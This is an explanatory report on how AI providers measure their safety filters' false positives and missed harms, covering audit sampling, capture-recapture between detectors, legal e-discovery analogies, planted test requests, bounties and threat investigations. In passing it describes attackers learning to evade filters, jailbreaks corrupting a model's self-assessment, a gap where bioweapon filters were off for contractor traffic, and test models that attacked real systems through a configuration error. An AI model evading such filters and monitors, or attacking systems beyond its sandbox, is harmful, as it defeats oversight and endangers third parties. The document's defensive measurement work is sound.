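The system card's tests come closer to a false positive rate, because Anthropic first tried to remove the sessions that the filter should block. It took mixed cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as secure coding, fixing known flaws or responding to an intrusion. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but still more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

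In a second test, on searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled conversations that its monitoring probes had picked out. An AI model graded them, with only aggregated results reported to protect privacy. The company separated searches in source code, which defenders usually have, from searches in compiled programs, which are more typical of attackers. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the defensive work than Fable 5. It also did slightly better than Opus 5 had at launch, but Anthropic thinks that difference is probably noise.

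Both tests compare filters on the same kind of material, so the improvement over Fable 5 is probably real. But the block rates apply only to the sessions that Anthropic selected. The first sample leaves out sessions that mix defence with something more ambiguous, where honest security workers may have the most trouble. The second excludes harmless conversations that the probes didn't flag. Users of the older models may also have been doing different work from those who now choose Fable 5.1.

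To turn such a result into an overall rate, a provider also needs to know how common the selected work is. Suppose 50,000 of the example's conversations are defensive security work and the filter blocks 10% of them. Those conversations account for 5,000 of the 10,000 wrongful blocks. Cutting their block rate to 4% would lower the overall false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.07%.

The 60% figure for Claude Code is harder to assess. Anthropic published it on the day it released Fable 5.1, saying users "can expect" it, so it can't come from general use of the new model. It could come from a replay, a silent run or a limited trial. A rate per session also depends on the main model. If Fable 5.1 finished the same job with half as many requests, interventions per session could fall by half without any change to the filter.

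### OpenAI and Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have published a comparable rate for live traffic. When OpenAI introduced a programme for verified security workers, it acknowledged that its cybersecurity classifiers might affect legitimate developers "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". Google has added probes to live versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

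Codex users noticed wrongful or unexplained switches to another model. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News user posted a log from 12 February in which GPT-5.2 had answered instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to a message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, rerouted users would be notified. A bug had reportedly flagged some users for cyber abuse by mistake. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI withdrew an update to Codex's automatic reviewer within four days after it had mistaken ordinary uploads to private code repositories for data theft.

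Failures like these should show up in a provider's logs as a sudden jump in flags on the day of a release. Graders can't tell from the log entry for one switch whether it was wrong, but they can use a jump to choose which entries to review.

### Why a flag rate falls

Gradual changes are harder to interpret. Suppose the example's filter flags 10,900 conversations one month and 10,000 the next, with the same amount of traffic. Chance would usually move the count by about 2%, so it is unlikely to explain a fall of 8%. There are at least four other possible explanations, and in the table each produces exactly 10,000 flags.

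| Explanation | Right flags | Wrongful blocks | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 900 | 10,000 | 100 | 8% |
| The filter has become more accurate | 900 | 9,100 | 100 | 9% |
| The provider has loosened the filter | 800 | 9,200 | 200 | 8% |
| Users whom it wrongly blocked have left | 900 | 9,100 | 100 | 9% |
| Attackers have learned to avoid it | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

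The last row is the most worrying because the filter no longer catches any harmful use. Flags have fallen by only 8%, since correct flags were a small part of the total, so a provider that watched only the flag rate could mistake this for a modest improvement.

Grading 500 flags would show whether the attackers had succeeded, because precision would then be zero, which is easy to tell from 8%. It wouldn't distinguish between the other explanations, because the margin of error, about 2.5 points, is wider than the difference between 8% and 9%. It helps more to run the current filter on stored traffic that the old filter has already screened. The filter has changed if it flags fewer conversations than the old one did, and the traffic has changed if it flags just as many.

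Users could realistically leave because of a filter. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said the company's users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If the people a filter blocks most often leave first, its false positive rate falls even though the filter hasn't improved. Honest users who stay may also learn to avoid words that trigger the filter, or stop using the model for certain kinds of work.

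A policy change can look like an improvement in accuracy, as with Fable 5.1's permission to search source code for vulnerabilities. Graders can separate the two by judging the same flagged conversations under both the old and new policies. A flag rate can also rise by design, as it did with Anthropic's July filter.

### Automatic detection of shifts

Grading takes time, so a provider may want an automatic warning when something changes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that watches only the scores a filter assigns. It stores the scores of 100 or 200 conversations from a normal period as a reference and keeps a moving window of the same number of recent scores. For every possible score, it compares the share of conversations below that score in the reference with the share in the window, and takes the largest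 difference, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The monitor raises an alarm when this difference exceeds a threshold that unchanged traffic seldom reaches.

Leong ran the monitor 800 times, on four classifiers and five kinds of shift. In 86.8% of runs, it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The classifier that revealed a shift soonest seemed to depend on the kind of shift, but this pattern largely disappeared when Leong accounted for runs without an alarm.

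These results come from very large shifts, from harmless reference prompts to mostly harmful traffic. Traffic on a commercial service would not change that much in a month. On varied traffic closer to real use, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative examples.

A short window can't detect a change in rare events. If a change affects a given share of conversations, the gap between the two curves can't exceed that share, except by chance. With two sets of 100 scores, the gap must be about 0.19 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the monitor would seldom detect a change that affected less than a fifth of traffic. To detect a tenfold rise in harmful use in the example, from 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations, it would need a window of over four million conversations.

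Counting flags would detect that rise much sooner. If recall stayed at 90%, the extra harmful conversations would add 8,100 flags to the usual 10,900. But if the extra conversations came from attackers who had learned to get low scores, neither the count nor the monitor would detect them.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the filter has become less accurate. Scores can shift because students return to university or the service launches in a new country, even if the filter works as well as before. Leong states that the experiment measured a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. To measure accuracy, someone has to judge a sample of conversations.

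Leong also tried a second monitor, which compares the classifier's internal representations of the text. In principle, it can react to an unfamiliar kind of request even if the filter scores it as harmless. Graders could then search the unfamiliar requests for misses, although most of these requests would probably be harmless.

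## How many missed harms can a random audit find?

Graders can't measure recall from flagged conversations alone, so they also have to read a sample of the 9,989,100 conversations that the filter in the example let through. If the sample is random, each unflagged conversation has a known chance of selection, and the graders can estimate the total number of missed harms from the number they find.

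### What a clean sample proves

Graders could read 10,000 random unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful even if the filter had missed some. Suppose it missed 100 harmful conversations among nearly ten million. A sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 misses on average, so about nine audits in ten would find nothing. Even if the filter had missed 1,000, more than a third of audits would find nothing.

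The audit does rule out very large numbers of misses. If a share *p* of unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the sample contains no misses, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 10,000 conversations, the bound is 0.03%, and 0.03% of 9,989,100 is about 3,000 misses. The lower bound on recall is then 900 out of 3,900, or 23%, even though the true recall is 90%.

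A single best estimate would be more misleading than this bound. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample that turns up no misses gives a false impression of perfect recall, so people who evaluate their own system have an incentive to keep the sample small. In the example, finding one missed harm among 10,000 conversations would give an estimate of 999 misses and a recall of 47%. The audit would therefore estimate recall at either 100% or at most 47%, never near the true 90%.

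Webber recommends reporting a range for recall. The method that performed best in Webber's tests generates many plausible counts of relevant items on each side of the cutoff, calculates recall for each pair of counts, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. For the clean sample of 10,000, it gives a range of about 26% to 100%.

### How large the sample has to be

A provider might settle for showing that recall is at least 80%, which allows up to 225 misses. By the rule of three, finding no misses in about 133,000 unflagged conversations would be enough. But a sample of that size would contain 1.3 of the 100 real misses on average, so the filter would fail the test about three-quarters of the time even though its recall is above 80%.

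Estimating recall takes even more reading. The table shows the range a typical audit of each size would produce if the filter actually misses 100 conversations.

| Random unflagged conversations read | Misses found | Recall, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | at least 23% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 62% to nearly 100% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 76% to 98% |
| 1.2 million | 12 | 84% to 95% |

Reading the conversations in the last row at two minutes each would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. An AI grader could read them much faster, but if it mislabeled just one in 10,000 harmless conversations as harmful, it would report 120 false misses along with the 12 real ones.

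The reason for these numbers is that only harmful conversations carry information about recall. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive the relationship for a random sample of all traffic:

*n* ≈ *R*(1 − *R*) / (*w*² × *ε*)

Here *R* is recall, *w* is the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) that the provider will accept, and *ε* is the prevalence. A 95% margin extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For a recall of 90%, a margin of five points and a prevalence of 0.01%, the formula gives about 1.4 million conversations. Halving the margin would quadruple that number, as would a prevalence one quarter as high.

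Marchant and Rubinstein contrast this with overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. The sample size needed to estimate accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence. A provider could estimate it from a few thousand conversations but would learn little, because a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate in the example.

Providers publish estimates for events this rare. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania, the same as the prevalence of harm in the example. It gave no margin of error but warned that small differences in measurement can change such numbers considerably, so it also relied on tests made up of difficult cases. People in distress mostly aren't trying to evade a detector, so their conversations are probably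 easier to find than attackers'.

### How lawyers audit discarded documents

American courts have dealt with a similar problem for years. In a civil lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, a process called discovery. Large companies hold millions of documents, so their lawyers select some with keyword searches or software and discard the rest. The discarded documents are called the null set, and the share of them that is relevant is called elusion. For a safety filter, the null set corresponds to unflagged traffic, and elusion corresponds to the share of that traffic that is harmful.

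*Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018) settled a dispute over such an audit. The city of Rockford and others were suing the drug maker Mallinckrodt over the price of a medicine. Mallinckrodt offered to discuss further searches if the plaintiffs had reason to believe documents were missing, but the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, the documents the search had not returned. The court sided with the plaintiffs, reasoning that sampling was the way to learn how much a search had missed and that Mallinckrodt had offered no evidence that it would cost too much.

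Mallinckrodt's proposal would have put the burden on the people least able to know what was missing. A provider that waits for outsiders to report missed harms does much the same.

The plaintiffs asked for a sample with 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2%. About 2,400 documents are enough, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 among discovery specialists. A 2% margin would be useless for the filter in the example, because 2% of unflagged traffic is about 200,000 conversations. Even if a sample of 2,399 unflagged conversations contained no misses, recall could be as low as 7%.

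Lawyers make this mistake too. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that specifying a sample by its margin of error suggests that the same margin applies to recall. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, give an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. Reviewers read 1,500 of the 491,500 discarded documents and find ten relevant ones, an elusion of 0.67%. Because the discarded pile is so large, the estimated recall is 67%, with a range from 41% to 83%, rather than the 99% or more that the low elusion might suggest. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the total of 10,000 as exact when it came from an earlier sample.

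Another court order, *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018), required a more elaborate audit for reviews that used software in an antitrust case about chicken. The audit takes samples from three piles: 500 documents judged relevant, 500 that a human rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded unread. An expert reads all 3,000 without knowing which pile each came from. The lawyers multiply the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of its pile, then calculate recall from the three totals.

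Under Gilbert's order, an estimated recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but isn't decisive. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents contain anything new and important. The opposing side receives the results and copies of any relevant, unprivileged documents the audit finds.

A provider could adopt the blind reading, the separate piles and the attention to what the misses contained. The sample sizes wouldn't carry over, because relevant documents are usually at least about 1% of a collection, while harmful conversations are 0.01% of traffic in the example. Attackers can also change their methods from month to month, while the documents in a lawsuit stay the same during the audit.

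### Sampling the riskiest conversations more heavily

Conversations that score just below the filter's threshold are much more likely to be harmful than those that score near zero, so it makes sense to read more of them. *Pretrial Order No. 44* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2020) applied this idea to documents by prescribing a random sample of 900 from the 250,000 that had scored highest below the cutoff. The parties would use the sample to retrain the software.

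To measure recall this way, the provider divides unflagged traffic into groups by score, which statisticians call strata, and samples each at a different rate. It then has to correct for having read some groups more heavily than others. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator does this by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*

The sum runs over the sampled conversations. *yᵢ* is 1 if conversation *i* is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *πᵢ* is its chance of being sampled. A harmful conversation with a one-in-five chance of being sampled counts as five if it is sampled and zero if it isn't, so it counts as one on average. The estimate is therefore right on average whether the scores are good or bad, as long as every conversation has some chance of being sampled.

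Suppose that 60 of the example's 100 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores, and graders read a random 2,000 of these. They find about 12 misses. Each counts as five because graders read one in five conversations, so the estimate for this group is 60 misses. Its standard error is √(60 × 0.8 / 0.2), or about 15.5, and the 95% range is roughly 30 to 90. A random sample of 2,000 from all unflagged conversations would contain 0.02 misses on average.

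Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a finer version that Pinterest runs daily to estimate how much prohibited content its users see. It makes each item's chance of selection proportional to its views times its risk score, instead of sorting items into groups. A small constant added to the score ensures that even items with very low scores can be drawn. At a fixed sample size, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with weighting by views alone. In the example, an elevenfold gain would raise the expected number of misses among 10,000 unflagged conversations from 0.1 to about one.

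Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate worse. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, weighting the sample by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Weighting by the square of the score narrowed it by a further 15%, but weighting by the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as it was with the score itself. With the fourth power, the sample rarely includes a harmful item with a low score, and when it does, that item gets a very large weight in the estimate.

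Scores also get worse at picking out violations as behaviour changes. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a severe decline of this kind, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but its interval became 63% wider. This failure is fairly benign for an auditor, because the wider interval shows that something is wrong.

### Why the other 40 misses stay out of reach

In the example, the remaining 40 misses are among 9,979,100 conversations with lower scores, or about one in 250,000. If graders read 8,000 of these, they will almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, up to 3,700 misses could then remain. This bound is worse than the 3,000 from a plain random sample of 10,000, because graders spent some of their reading on the riskiest group. If they did find a miss, it would have a weight of about 1,250, so the estimated total number of misses would rise from 60 to about 1,300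 and the estimated recall would fall from 94% to 41%.

No way of dividing the reading between groups solves this. The textbook rule, Neyman allocation, gives each group a share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses an approximate version to evaluate language models with fewer labelled cases. In the example, with 10,000 conversations to read, the rule would assign about 370 to the riskiest group and 9,630 to the rest, because the rest is so much larger. The standard error of the estimated total would be about 207, which is lower than the 316 for a plain random sample but still twice the number of misses.

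A provider on this budget would do better to measure the riskiest group well and state that it hasn't measured the rest. The result still sets a ceiling on recall. If there are about 60 misses in the riskiest group, recall can't be much above 94%, however few there are elsewhere.

To find more misses, the provider needs another way to identify suspicious conversations. With a cascade like Anthropic's, it can use the logs to find conversations that the first stage escalated and the second cleared. At the 5.5% escalation rate reported by Cunningham and colleagues, the example would have about 539,000 such conversations. If all 100 misses were among them, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about two. But this sample would exclude any harmful conversations that the first stage failed to escalate.

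A second model can help with those if it makes different mistakes from the filter. Suppose its 20,000 most suspicious conversations, outside the group already sampled, contain 25 of the remaining 40 misses. Reading 4,000 of them would find about five. The provider's estimate would then cover 85 of the 100 misses, with a standard error of about 18. The last 15 would be conversations that neither model rated as suspicious. These may include the most skilful attacks, such as conversations in code words, since an attack designed to get past one detector may well get past another.

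Auditors can also adjust the sampling as they go. Marchant and Rubinstein draw cases in batches and use the labels from each batch to decide where to look next. Their method matched or beat the alternatives, including plain random and stratified sampling, in all but one of seven tests. In a filter audit, if auditors found a few missed harms involving code words, they would sample more conversations like those. But they would still need luck, or a score that suggested possible harm, to find the first one.

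Several recent papers address the related problem of how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its method draws answers from a less safe model, which produces harmful ones more often, and reweights them to estimate the original model's rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that measuring a one-in-100,000 event may take on the order of a million ordinary samples. Its method saves computing by concentrating on the more informative partly written answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts for deeper testing without first estimating how often each one fails.

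These methods work because researchers can generate as many answers as their computing budget allows. A provider has only the conversations its users had, and running the model again doesn't add real attacks to them. It could use the methods to find out how often a known attack would succeed, but not how often people try it.

### Correcting for conversations that nobody checked

A provider's staff usually read some unflagged conversations for reasons other than the audit, such as a tip about an account. These conversations contain more harm than a random sample, so adding them to the audit introduces verification bias, because the checked conversations no longer represent the unchecked ones.

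Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary cancer screening programme. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan and 400 a normal one. Doctors biopsy 75 people in the abnormal group and find 50 cancers. They biopsy 40 people in the normal group and find five. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

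Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that the cancer rate among the people who had a biopsy also applies to the others with the same scan result. That gives about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group, so recall is only 57%. In symbols:

recall = (*n*₁*h*₁/*v*₁) / (*n*₁*h*₁/*v*₁ + *n*₂*h*₂/*v*₂)

For a filter, *n* is the number of conversations in a group, *v* is the number that graders checked, and *h* is the number of checked conversations that were harmful. Subscript 1 means flagged conversations and 2 means unflagged ones. The calculation is the same as in the chicken case, and each checked conversation gets a weight of *n*/*v*, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

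The correction is valid only if nothing except the filter's decision influenced which conversations people checked. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random." A random audit meets it by design, but checks prompted by tips don't. Suppose investigators read 5,000 unflagged conversations from reported accounts and find ten harmful ones. Applying the formula to all unflagged traffic would then give about 20,000 misses and a recall of 4%.

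If the provider records why staff opened each conversation, it can treat the reported accounts as their own group. Suppose these accounts had 20,000 unflagged conversations, and investigators chose the 5,000 at random from them. The provider would then estimate 40 misses for the group, but it would still need a separate random sample from all other accounts.

The same condition applies to precision, so a sample of flags has to be random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased when doctors choose which patients to check based only on the test result, but not when they also use other information about the patient.

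Even where the assumption holds, the correction can't compensate for finding too few missed cases. In the cancer example, the corrected recall is 77% if the 40 biopsies find two missed cancers, 87% if they find one, and 100% if they find none. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a real study of a cervical cancer test, which had reported a corrected recall of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, which found no missed cases. Finding just one would have lowered the corrected recall to 70%.

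*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg–Greenes method to three screening tests for prostate cancer. A provider could apply the extended method to the filter, a second classifier and a monitor of account behaviour, estimating the harmful share for each of the eight possible combinations of results. Conversations that passed all three checks would still make up nearly all the traffic, and any miss found among them would have by far the largest weight in the estimate.

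## What other evidence reveals missed harms?

Nearly all the conversations that reviewers read in a random audit are harmless. Other methods start from known or suspected harm, so they find misses much faster, but they seldom show how many remain. Some give a rate, some only a lower bound on the number of misses, and some only examples.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and later taking a second. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two detectors of harmful conversations. If the filter catches *n*₁ harmful conversations, a second detector catches *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, the Lincoln–Petersen formula estimates the total:

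*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The filter in the example catches 900 harmful conversations. Suppose a second detector checks the same 10 million conversations and catches 700 harmful ones, of which the filter had flagged 630. The formula gives 900 × 700 / 630 = 1,000, which is the true total. The filter flagged 630 of the second detector's 700, so its recall is 90%.

The 95% range for the total is about 986 to 1,014, which puts recall between 89% and 91%. Reading 1.2 million random unflagged conversations gave a much wider range for recall, from 84% to 95%.

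However, the formula assumes the detectors are independent, meaning the second is as likely to catch a harmful conversation the filter missed as one the filter flagged. Here it catches 70% of each. Real detectors tend to miss the same conversations, because disguised requests are harder for both to catch than plainly worded ones. Suppose the second detector still catches 700, but the filter had flagged 680 of them. The formula now gives a total of about 926, which implies 26 misses instead of 100 and a recall of 97%. The 95% range, about 921 to 932, doesn't reveal the error, since it excludes the true total of 1,000.

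Detectors that specialise in different harms cause the opposite error. With an overlap of 600, the formula would give 1,050.

Every harmful conversation that only the second detector caught is a miss, however much the two detectors' catches overlap. There are 70 of these in the first case, so recall can't be above 93%, and 20 in the second, so recall can't be above 98%. Two detectors therefore always give a lower bound on the number of misses, but they give a miss rate only if they are independent.

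Anthropic has had a candidate for the second detector since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's answers to have it assess the conversation's safety. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a human should look. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

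The 78% is the same kind of figure as the 630 out of 700. It equals the recall of self-assessment only if the conversations the stronger classifier flags are in fact harmful and are typical of all harmful use. It is more likely to be too high, because the calculation leaves out harmful conversations that both detectors miss.

False positives also affect the estimate. At a false positive rate of 1%, the second detector in the example would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations along with its 700 harmful ones. If the two detectors' false positives were unrelated, they would share about 100 of them, and putting the raw counts into the formula would give an estimate of 1.5 million harmful conversations. Graders have to remove the false positives first, which at two minutes per conversation would take about 3,400 hours for the second detector alone. They could start with the high-priority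 cases, but the estimate would then cover only those.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, doubts that a model can reliably report on itself. If a jailbreak has gotten Claude to answer, Claude then judges the exchange with the jailbreak still in view, whereas a separate moderation model is at least isolated from it. Self-assessment can also be expected to share blind spots with Anthropic's filter, because the first stage of the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built reads numbers from inside the main model. But the blind spots can't be identical, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

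A provider can reduce the problem by applying the formula separately to each kind of harm. A third detector would also help show whether two of the detectors overlap more than chance would predict.

The formula can't be used on counts that have no overlap. Anthropic made 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house, NCMEC, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. The classifier's count includes only material that hash matching had not confirmed, so the overlap is zero by definition and the formula would divide by zero. Anthropic could instead run the classifier on the files that hash matching caught. The share it recognised would estimate its recall on known images, though new images might be harder to recognise.

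### Scanning old traffic again

A provider that stores conversations can scan them again later, once it has a better model. Each harmful conversation it finds among those the original filter didn't flag is a miss. The total is a lower bound, because the newer model also misses some harmful conversations.

Anthropic's search for failures in its own cybersecurity tests, which did not involve user traffic, shows how incomplete a first look can be. The models were supposed to be in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and some attacked real systems. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter whether the company could affirm that there were no others, and what its review of 141,006 runs had covered.

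Anthropic did not discover a fourth case, from January, until August. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that finding all four required scanning about 481 million transcripts. The commentator thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. A re-scan finds only what someone decides to look for, and often people look only after a failure elsewhere.

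### Traffic that never reaches the filter

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a failure that no audit of a filter's own log could have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the figures. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

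About 50,000 people had this access, and in eleven months they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but by Anthropic's account many of the checks would not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat model. The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened.

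Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message that people sent during the period for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

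Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument has some merit, since the company expects a would-be weapon maker without expertise to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Assessing each contractor's requests together would test the argument better than judging transcripts one at a time.

The evidence is good for the 62 transcripts that staff read in full, but weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. According to a footnote in the report, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026, and a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's requests would have looked like ordinary work. Finding 30 harmless transcripts among the 378 still leaves room for as many as 34 concerning ones.

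The scan's recall was also unknown. Anthropic could estimate it from its red-teaming records, because it knows what it asked testers to do. If testers had carried out 500 attacks on biological topics and the scan had picked out 378, its recall on such attacks would be about 76%.

The gap also affected Anthropic's published assessments. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), released while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed real-time filters among the safeguards. In August, Anthropic raised the February rating to "low" because that assessment had not considered the feedback platforms.

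A filter's error rates exclude traffic that never reaches it. Suppose another million conversations bypass the filter in the example because of a similar setting, and 100 of them are harmful. Recall calculated from the filter's log would still be 90%, even after a perfect audit of all 9,989,100 unflagged conversations. Across all use, however, the filter would have caught 900 of 1,100 harmful conversations, or 82%. A larger audit sample wouldn't help, because auditors would draw it from the same log, which omits the conversations that bypassed the filter.

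A simple comparison of totals would help more. The provider can use billing or computing records to count the conversations the main model answered, then subtract those the filter scored. Any difference is unfiltered traffic. Such checks seem worth running routinely, since Anthropic concluded that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

### Planting known cases

Airports measure how often baggage screeners miss weapons by using software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. The location of every inserted picture is known, so the misses are easy to count.

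A provider could do the same by sending harmful requests through ordinary-looking accounts on its live service and measuring the share its filter catches. If recall is 90%, about 138 planted requests are enough for a margin of error of five percentage points, whereas a random sample of all traffic would need about 1.4 million conversations.

Recall measured with planted requests applies only to the kinds of request the provider plants. Suppose the filter catches 98% of plainly worded requests and 60% of disguised ones. A test that plants only plain requests would give a recall of 98%, even if half of real misuse is disguised and the true recall is 79%. Copying requests from confirmed misuse makes the test more realistic, but it over-represents attacks that someone has already caught.

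Launch tests have the same weakness, but planting also tests the whole path that a customer's request takes, including the account settings, routing and logging. If Anthropic had taken a request that its filter reliably blocked in the laboratory and sent it through the contractor platforms each day, it would have discovered the gap on the first day. The request doesn't need to resemble a real attack to test this path.

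Planted threats also help keep airport screeners alert, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. A software filter doesn't have this problem, but the staff who review its flags might. The provider has to remove planted requests from its statistics, because in the example, 138 of them would otherwise raise the apparent number of harmful conversations by 14%.

Anthropic plans a similar test of the slower, more powerful classifiers that search for misuse after the fact. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) commits the company to running them on traffic from its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find jailbreaks. Participants report which attempts got past the live filter, so Anthropic can calculate what share of those the slower classifiers detected. That share would probably be higher than for real attackers, because participants have permission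 to attack and little reason to hide.

Known cases can also show which stage of a system misses the harmful ones. The August report includes an evaluation of the two-stage monitoring that Anthropic uses on its internal AI agents. According to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. Overall recall alone would not have shown that the second stage was responsible.

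### Bounties, investigations and tips

Bug bounties mainly measure how much effort an attack takes. In a public challenge against an earlier Anthropic filter for chemical weapons, 339 participants got past the filter on the first question, but only four did so on all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that worked across a whole domain. For 50 hours' work, the top payment comes to $520 an hour. These figures suggest what an attack would cost a skilled person, but they don't show how often people attempt one.

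The number of reports also depends on who is looking. Anthropic has invited researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. If few arrive, the filter may be strong, or researchers may be spending their time on other work. thezvi concludes from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks much better than Anthropic's other channels do, and doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what is possible.

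Capture-recapture could make such reports more informative. If bounty hunters found ten jailbreaks, the institute found 20, and two were the same, the formula would give an estimate of about 100 in total. This estimate is very rough because the overlap is only two, and it is probably too low because both groups are likely to find the easiest jailbreaks first.

Threat investigations uncover real misuse, but they provide examples and don't measure how common it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks. Such a total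 can rise because misuse is growing or because the company has hired more investigators.

A disrupted operation doesn't always mean the filter missed something. The filter may not have covered that kind of activity, or its flag may have started the investigation. If providers published how they first learned of each operation, outsiders could at least count the ones the filter didn't reveal.

The cases do show how much misuse can come from a few sources. One group of criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and a Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations. If a single operation accounts for 300 of the 1,000 harmful conversations in the example, and the filter misses all of them but still catches 90% of the other 700, its recall for the month falls to 63%. Recall can therefore change sharply from one month to the next, even if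 the filter stays the same.

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in these cases, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. It cites the strong safeguards on those models, which may well be part of the reason. But Fable 5 launched in June and was unavailable until 1 July, so it was in general use for only about two of the months covered. The report also omits any operation that nobody detected.

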